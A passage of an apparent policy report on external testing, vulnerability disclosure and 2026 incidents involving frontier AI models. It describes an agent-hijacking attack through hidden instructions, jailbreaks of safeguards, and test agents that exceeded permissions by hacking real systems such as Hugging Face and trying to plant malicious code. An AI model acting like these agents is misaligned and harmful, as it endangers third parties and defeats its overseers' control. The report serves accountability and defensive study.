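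Criminals might claim to be researchers. The rules of conduct address much of this risk, because anyone who harms real users or publishes a working attack before the developer can respond would lose protection. A harder problem is that under a voluntary safe harbour, the company decides who acted in good faith. A researcher whose findings embarrass the company may reasonably want that protection guaranteed by law.

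Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for biological jailbreaks paid up to $25,000, but only to approved applicants, who had to keep their findings secret. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a voluntary standard safe harbour for AI research. The filter-free access that made ExploitGym possible is another improvement, and the Forum's proposed severity scale could help developers prioritise reports. But most of these measures help people whom a company has already approved, and do much less for a graduate student who stumbles on a flaw. None of them creates a shared reporting centre.

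### Access and the freedom to publish

| | Access | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Models on sale, with some safeguards relaxed | Competitors, each being tested by the other | Each company published its own findings |
| METR, 2025 | Unredacted report, internal evidence, answers from staff | Non-profit that needs companies' cooperation | Anthropic reviewed the text and changed nothing |
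| METR, autumn 2026 | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | As in 2025, with free use of Anthropic's models | METR gave its conclusions; Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| ExploitGym, 2026 | Models with safety filters off | Academic design, with company co-authors | Joint paper with methods and scores |
| Academic with an ordinary account | The public product | No tie to the developer | Free to publish, at some legal risk |

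Outsiders with the deepest access could disclose the least of what they saw. Some of this is unavoidable, because deeper access exposes real secrets, which can be stolen from outsiders too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which covered only public models, and had later probed its systems.

A company can protect its secrets without having a veto over a reviewer's conclusions, and METR's agreements have begun to separate the two. The company still decides what counts as a secret. METR's 2025 practice of commenting on each kind of redaction partly addresses this, and a university laboratory could do the same if a company agreed to let it in. But METR got its access by negotiating with each company, and few academics have the staff or standing to do that.

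## Government testing before release in the United States and Britain

Since 2024, leading developers have let government bodies in the United States and Britain test some of their models before release. METR has to negotiate for the evidence it sees, but government testers are better placed to get it because companies have obvious reasons to stay on good terms with the state. Government staff can also hold security clearances, which helps them judge answers that METR cannot because the necessary knowledge is secret.

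### How a voluntary test works

The first US agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement by the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes each one as a memorandum of understanding. Such a document records how two parties intend to work together and usually has less force than a contract. The agreements set out how CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The announcement mentioned no minimum testing period and no penalty for skipping testing.

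The developer then gives the testers access to the model, often in a form that the public never sees. Companies frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced a later set of agreements. Testers need these versions because filters can hide what a model could do for someone who stole it or bypassed the filters, as the ExploitGym results showed. They also need the ordinary version to find out how hard the filters are to defeat.

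The later agreements also support testing in classified settings. For example, a model might explain how to correct a fault in a weapon design, and whether the explanation is right may be a state secret. The company's own scientists then cannot check it and may not realise they have a problem, but CAISI can bring in people who know the answer. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. The Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) records a separate agreement between the two departments to work together on testing advanced models. The Energy Department oversees the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons.

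After testing, the testers tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to do about it. NIST calls the intended result "voluntary product improvements".

The public usually learns much less. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, but NIST's announcement gave only the total, not how many had found something serious or led a company to change a product. The arrangement depends on some confidentiality, since few companies would give an unfinished product to an agency that might describe it in public.

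### Two tests that changed a product

In September 2025, OpenAI described one test by each government body. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses its own computer to carry out tasks on the web. CAISI got early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. Its staff found two conventional security flaws that OpenAI's other protections seemed to make harmless. They combined the flaws with "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The attack could take over the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. It worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

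AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it access that ordinary users lack, including prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with some protections removed. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some classifiers.

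These examples show what outside specialists can add. CAISI's attack required knowledge of ordinary computer security and of the odd ways AI agents fail, and OpenAI's engineers had not combined the two. But the 50% success rate comes from an attack by experts who had been shown how the system worked, so it is a poor guide to how often a criminal would have succeeded. More importantly, CAISI found its attack after the product was on sale, so early access helped but did not prevent the release of a vulnerable product.

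### From two companies to five

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. Neither announcement included Amazon or Meta, although both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The new tests focus on hacking, biological risks and chemical weapons, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026).

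The purpose of the agreements had also changed. In 2024 the stated aim was to advance "the science of AI safety", and the US institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to companies. By 2026 CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and the May announcement did not mention Britain. NIST now described the work in terms of national security and said it would also help the government understand the state of international competition in AI.

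An agency can measure a model's ability to hack whether it mainly wants safer products or also wants to protect a national lead, so much of the testing may look the same. The two aims can conflict when the agency decides what to do with a finding, because sharing it widely could make products safer but weaken the country's lead.

### The dispute over Gemini

What a promise to test before release requires depends on what counts as a "release". Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental", and published its model card, which summarises the model's safety tests, about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it made at the Seoul summit. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, described a wider worry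 among civil society groups that the company was failing to keep its pledges through "a novel way to release new models".

Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments and that AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. This did not address the main complaint, which was about timing. The critics considered a model deployed once the public could use it, but Google had explained the late model card by saying that an experimental release was a way to gather feedback before general availability.

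The Seoul text does not settle whether Google broke a promise about AISI, but Google could plausibly claim that it did not. Signers promised to assess risks before deploying a model, but the text did not define deployment. They also promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all".

The critics still have the stronger argument about the purpose of such a pledge. An experimental label does not make a model harder to misuse, and tests completed after the public has access cannot prevent misuse that happens before they finish. If a company may decide when a release begins, it can also decide when its duty to test begins. The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible. That definition would have removed most of the ambiguity with little downside, but AISI had no power to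 impose it.

Hersey saw the companies' cooperation with testing bodies as part of an attempt to avoid strict American and British rules. This may well be one of their motives. The tests still have value, as the fixes to ChatGPT Agent show, but such a motive suggests that companies will prefer pledges that leave them room for interpretation.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Plans for a new US order followed Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. SiliconANGLE cites a New York Times report from early May that officials were discussing a formal review of all new AI models. The order President Trump signed on 2 June was much narrower.

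Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, several agencies were to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects government communications, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could do three things:

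- ask the government whether a model under development qualifies;
- give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the second item, the order allows for government access up to 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, instead described a review of up to a month before public release. If a company planned to give a model to banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, government access could begin on 1 September, two months before the public had it. Because "up to 30 days" is a maximum, a company that offered two days would still be within the wording.

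Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the order allowed 90 days. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for that version on 21 May, telling reporters that he did not want to "get in the way" of the American lead over China. Thirty days is probably enough for automated hacking tests but would be tight for slower work. METR took more than two months to review a single Anthropic risk report in 2025, and trials with human participants can take longer.

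The same fear of falling behind explains why the order stayed voluntary. The White House said that oversight of all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", O'Brien reported. Under the signed text, early access cannot be interpreted as a licensing or clearance requirement, The Washington Times (2026) noted. The order also does not use the Defense Production Act, which President Biden relied on in 2023 to demand test results. Democratic senator Mark Warner welcomed the new order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

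Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also welcomed the policy. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called it a step in the right direction, but worried that the NSA director's wide discretion could let the government "weaponize" it against a company it was fighting. Anthropic was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related objection that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for partners. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers.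 However, they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency whose work they were checking than of the companies.

The order does not name CAISI, although the Commerce Department had just made it the industry's main point of contact for testing. Commerce has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. A developer may therefore deal with CAISI on biology and chemistry, and with an NSA-led process on hacking.

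### The framework nobody could read

At the start of July, the US government was negotiating with AI companies over voluntary standards for releasing new models. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that the standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use the models in the US and abroad. An announcement was possible within a week.

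On 3 August, about when the order's 60-day period ended, a White House official said the administration had finalised voluntary tests of hacking ability and would discuss them with companies. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report results. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the start date was also undisclosed.

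The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear at that point which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker could learn from them. Those reasons do not apply to the timetable, the list of agencies involved or the rules for choosing partners. Without seeing those, an outsider cannot tell whether a company has done what the framework asks. The 2023 pledges were vague, but they were public, so anyone could score the companies against them.

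### How voluntary was it?

Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory clearance, his administration took two models off the market. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total testing the model's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. None of the testers had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a very wide range of forbidden tasks.

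On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. The government relied on export controls, so it did not need the power that the June order had disclaimed.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but that it understood the concern to be a particular jailbreak. It had seen a demonstration of the technique uncovering a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. An administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, as Lawrence reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

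Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because the government did not publish its evidence and Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down. Both accounts are consistent with the tests before launch, since a search for universal jailbreaks can find none even when narrower ones exist. Anthropic itself doubted that any model could be perfectly resistant. But no public rule established how serious a narrow jailbreak had to be before a model should be withdrawn.

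The models returned about two and a half weeks later. Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers only the one technique. The government obtained this safety improvement by withdrawing a product from all its users, after a voluntary test had failed to resolve the matter in advance.

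The episode made it harder for other companies to treat government requests as voluntary. In late June OpenAI limited its new models to trusted partners at the government's request. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which carries a CNBC report, cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could have early access. A White House official denied that it approved releases and said that their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". That may be legally correct, but a company that had just watched a rival lose its best product for more than two weeks would still think hard before refusing a request.

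### Britain's access depends on Washington

AISI grew out of the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in 2023. Nearly all the models it most needs to examine belong to American companies.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop giving Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) new models before release. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports another explanation: "because they're American companies". The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to the Russian news report *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (Kommersant,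 2026). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

The security argument has some merit, since a model that is very good at hacking is dangerous to anyone who has not yet patched their systems, and each additional tester is another potential source of a leak. But AISI had helped test Fable 5 only three months earlier, and withholding a model from AISI also means losing experienced testers who might find a problem before the public does.

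The administration soon dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that American developers could again give AISI early access. AISI had no legal means of ending the interruption.

### Expertise without authority

The case for voluntary testing is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. Government testers can use secret knowledge that no company has, and CAISI sees unreleased models from five competitors who would not show them to each other. Companies have also given testers prototypes and models without safeguards, and explained how their systems work. A law could require companies to hand over the files, but it would be harder to compel their engineers to be helpful.

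However, voluntary access is least dependable when a test is likely to be inconvenient. A company in a hurry can call its release experimental, and a government can ask a company to withhold a model from an ally. Neither CAISI's agreements nor the June order lets testers delay a launch until they finish. The administration went slightly further on 9 October, when its AI task force declared that companies must report security incidents but named no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

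The American government can stop a model when it wants to, but it lacks a limited, predictable power to do so, with a published threshold, a fixed time for tests and a way for the company to contest the result. Export controls offer none of these, and a company facing them has less reason to volunteer bad news about its next model. Requiring companies to give the government access for testing for a set period would be much less intrusive than what happened to Fable 5.

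Britain would find it harder to ensure that a model is tested before its first release. Parliament could require a developer to let AISI test a model before offering it to British customers, but the developer could respond by launching in the United States first. The model would then already be in use elsewhere by the time AISI tested it.

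## Claude Mythos Preview and the sharing of newly found software flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its own test results. No regulator required this, and the executive order on early government access came two months later. The test results also led to a large exchange of information about flaws in other people's software. These flaws were in browsers, operating systems and the free code that much of the internet runs on, whereas Frontier Model Forum members warn each other about weaknesses in AI models.

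### What the tests found

In the weeks before the announcement on 7 April, Anthropic had the model search widely used software for "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands, mostly without human steering, including some in every major operating system and browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had hit five million times without catching the problem.

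Mythos Preview's advantage over earlier models was especially large in writing exploits, the working attacks counted in ExploitGym. It produced 181 usable exploits for the Firefox browser, while Anthropic's previous flagship produced two (Schneier on Security, *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, 2026). In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic research post, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call this jump one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

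AISI also tested Mythos Preview and found it better at hacking than earlier models but unable to reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking, so no rule written in advance required the company to hold the model back. Anthropic held it back because it had no safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous uses, and it planned to test new ones on a less capable model first. This speaks well of Anthropic's judgement, but a less cautious company with the same test results could have put the model on sale.

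### Project Glasswing

Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations, in what it called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything comparable. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Google, a direct competitor in AI. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

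Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. They had asked for the confidentiality agreements themselves, an Anthropic spokeswoman said in a statement quoted by Tech Brew. This is plausible, because few companies want outsiders to know how many flaws their products have. But for about the first month, a partner that learned something useful to a hospital might have been unable to pass it on. In May, Anthropic began letting partners share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups, software maintainers and the public, Quartz (2026) reported. The new terms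 do not require partners to share.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also said that, to the company's knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Claude Mythos Preview. One week later, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class. Outside testers had already spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards, so the company must have been closer to a release than its statement suggested.

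### From finding a flaw to publishing it

Anthropic also searches open-source software itself. It handles what it finds through coordinated disclosure, a long-standing practice in which the finder of a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling everyone else:

1. Claude searches the code and produces a list of possible flaws.
2. One of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, judges its severity and writes a report. Anthropic sends some findings without this check, for example when maintainers ask for them.
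3. The maintainer, who is the person or group responsible for the software, gets the report privately, with a suggested fix where possible.
4. The maintainer writes and releases a patch, and users install it.
5. Anthropic publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner.

The secrecy keeps attackers from learning about a flaw while users are still exposed, and the deadline stops a maintainer from ignoring it indefinitely. Meanwhile, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding so that anyone can later check that the company has not changed its account.

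Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter deadlines for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. Maintainers will have 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others, with a possible 14-day extension if they are making progress. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the target is seven days. There is a good argument for shorter deadlines, because other AI models can probably find the same flaws, so each extra week of secrecy protects users less than it used to. However, maintainers may not have any more time to work on fixes than they did before.

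### Too many reports, too few maintainers

The number of patches has grown much more slowly than the number of reports. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the reports and patches up to 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November:

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
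| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws rose by 3,491 and the number of patched flaws by 532, or between six and seven new reports for every new patch. The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500. The actual backlog may be somewhat smaller because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, but a patch protects only the users who install it.

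Human checking is the first constraint. By November the security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the nearly 38,000 possible flaws, about one in six, and confirmed 94% of those as real. This rate makes the model look slightly better than it is, since it includes flaws already reported by others and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the firms' check, so the maintainers have to weed out any false alarms in those reports themselves.

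The second constraint is how quickly maintainers can fix flaws. Many are volunteers who were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its disclosures. Companies that fix their own code move much faster. In three weeks, business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

Sending a finished fix with each report may help. The security firm Trail of Bits runs an initiative that does this. Maintainers have accepted fixes for 466 of the 2,036 potential bugs it reported, or 23%, compared with 12% for Anthropic's reports. The projects differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. To add capacity, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites on 25 June with about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Akrites gives critical open-source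 projects a shared response team and a single disclosure process.

Outsiders have also questioned the figures. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. In late summer, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the company's dashboard, which showed 421 patched flaws, with its detailed ledger, which showed only 202. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone could repeat the comparison because Anthropic had published the ledger.

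An inflated severity rating does harm when maintainers are short of time, because they use the ratings to decide what to fix first. Delay is also a problem. Garrity found that 18 flaws had been fixed before Anthropic reported them, so the effort of checking and reporting them was largely wasted.

### How far the evidence supports Anthropic

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review published by the research organisation Epoch AI on 11 June 2026, examined the public evidence for the two abilities separately.

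To measure skill at writing exploits, it combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of that trend. Some sceptics had thought the two models equal, partly because they were using scores from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

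The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, newly recorded high and critical flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview produced five findings, and one was a real but minor vulnerability. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

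The review therefore supports the decision to withhold the model better than it supports the publicity about finding flaws. Anthropic restricted access mainly because the model was good at writing exploits, and the evidence of a jump in ability is strongest there. The review also suggests that organisations outside Glasswing with enough money and staff could have done much useful searching with models already on sale.

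### Unauthorised access and the choice of partners

Members of a private Discord group got around the restriction on Mythos Preview the day Anthropic announced the model, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks, but it still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, and The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

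David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, thought a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Adding partners gets more software fixed but makes such leaks more likely. The organisations Anthropic added in June had to meet its security requirements before they got access.

Critics objected more fundamentally to Anthropic choosing the partners. The April essay on Schneier on Security accepted that the company was trying to act responsibly, but argued that a private business was deciding which critical infrastructure to defend first, while people who depend on a hospital or power grid outside the programme had no say. The essay called for independent audits, published error rates and funded access for academic researchers. In HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*,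 a former employee of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, argued that Glasswing "protects the protected" because the operators most in need of help have no security teams able to run such a model.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* quotes Anthropic's reply to the general complaint: "We are not confident that everybody should have access right now." Anthropic also argued that fixing the most widely used software protects billions of people who never use the model. In June it added partners including power, water and healthcare organisations, and it estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. In October it moved Glasswing members into a larger programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

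This is a good answer on who benefits. A small water company gains when Microsoft fixes Windows, although someone must still install the update, and Microsoft cannot fix the specialised equipment that runs the pumps. But the answer does not address the objection about who should decide. Anthropic partly conceded this objection at the launch, when it suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually be the best place for such work. The June executive order later offered developers a way to choose early partners jointly with the government.

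### The HAWK signature scheme

Mythos Preview also found a weakness that was much easier to share, in a proposed method for digital signatures called HAWK. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK's designers hoped it would resist future quantum computers and had entered it in a public competition run by NIST.

HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Working with one Anthropic researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, the model found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. This took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking a small practice version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The versions meant for real use remained impractical to break.

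According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company showed HAWK's designers the attack in June and agreed with them on when to publish. Anthropic published the result on 28 July, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they had confirmed the attack and said that the obvious repairs would make the scheme uncompetitive.

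Sharing the finding was easy, mainly because nobody was using HAWK yet, so there were no patches to install, and Anthropic knew whom to tell. The finding was also easy to check because the whole attack could run against the practice version. By contrast, two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in another of the model's results, on a weakened form of the widely used AES cipher.

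The designers had invited attacks, too. NIST's competition is meant to expose weak candidates before anyone relies on them, and Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a human researcher reached similar results later that week, so secrecy would not have helped for long. Disclosure also carried little risk for Anthropic, since the weakness was in someone else's design and finding it was good publicity for Claude.

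A similar weakness in a cipher already in use would be far harder to handle. Thousands of products might need changes, no single maintainer could make them all, and publishing the weakness could help attackers for years. Anthropic raised this possibility in July and said that academia, government and industry would need to work out a response together.

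## The 2026 test incidents and how news of them spread

In the summer of 2026, AI developers had to decide how to share their own failures as well as flaws in other people's work. During cyber tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, some models reached real systems outside the tests and acted against them without permission. The testers had to work out what had happened, tell the organisations affected and decide how much to tell everyone else.

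Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, made the first announcement:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to search the records of 141,006 test runs and halts its cyber tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
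| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its contractor and the organisations affected |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| 4 August | AISI reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident, from January |
| 17 and 29 September | Press reports describe earlier activity against Hugging Face and earlier warnings inside OpenAI |

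### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and disclosed it three days after it ended. The company knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model powered them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research network. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

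OpenAI (2026) announced the link the next day and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did discover the activity on OpenAI's own network, but OpenAI had to compare evidence with Hugging Face, the victim, to confirm the connection.

The dates allow a rough comparison of how long each tester took to notice an incident and then to disclose it:

| Incident | When it happened | When the tester found it | Delay before discovery | From discovery to public disclosure |
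|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7–9 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic's first three | April onwards | 24 July | About three months for the earliest | 6 days |
| AISI's | 25–28 July | 28 July | Up to 3 days | 7 days |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | About seven months | One to six weeks |

The testers mostly told the public within a week of learning what had happened. Anthropic took much longer to notice, and the two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not detected anything either. They might never have found out if Anthropic had not looked. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does not make the company discover it sooner.

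### The search that followed

Anthropic said it began its search because of OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents involving six test runs and urges other developers to search their own records. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, Meta later made an admission similar to OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

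Within three days of one company disclosing a failure, a competitor found a related failure that it had missed for months. This is the best evidence so far that voluntary disclosure can work quickly.

But the warning could have gone out sooner. OpenAI had known since late June that agents in one of its hacking tests were using its research network in ways the company had not intended. OpenAI's summary of its findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), mentions a notice to the maker of the affected software but none to other developers. The Frontier Model Forum has a confidential channel for such warnings, but Anthropic's account mentions only the public announcement as having prompted the company to act.

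AISI found its incident independently, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to notify the users involved.

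The actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement and one day after Anthropic had identified its three incidents, one of which involved Mythos 5. Anthropic had already halted its own cyber tests. AISI is not among the parties Anthropic lists as notified on 27 July, though Anthropic may have warned it privately. AISI had also given the agents internet access on purpose, so news of accidental access at Anthropic might not have changed its plans. Still, a team about to test Mythos 5 with reduced safeguards would clearly have found it useful to know that the model had recently attacked real systems.

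Several public accounts also made it possible to look for a common cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that its agents discussed with each other during the incident. AISI had misconfigured some of its tasks, which led the agent to believe wrongly that there was no legitimate solution. In two of Anthropic's first three incidents, the model had trouble reaching its intended target. Impossible tasks seem to lead models to try options that their testers never meant to allow. That can't be the whole explanation, because AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly.

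### What Anthropic's first search missed

Anthropic relied on AI agents to search its records in July because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR's planned investigation. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

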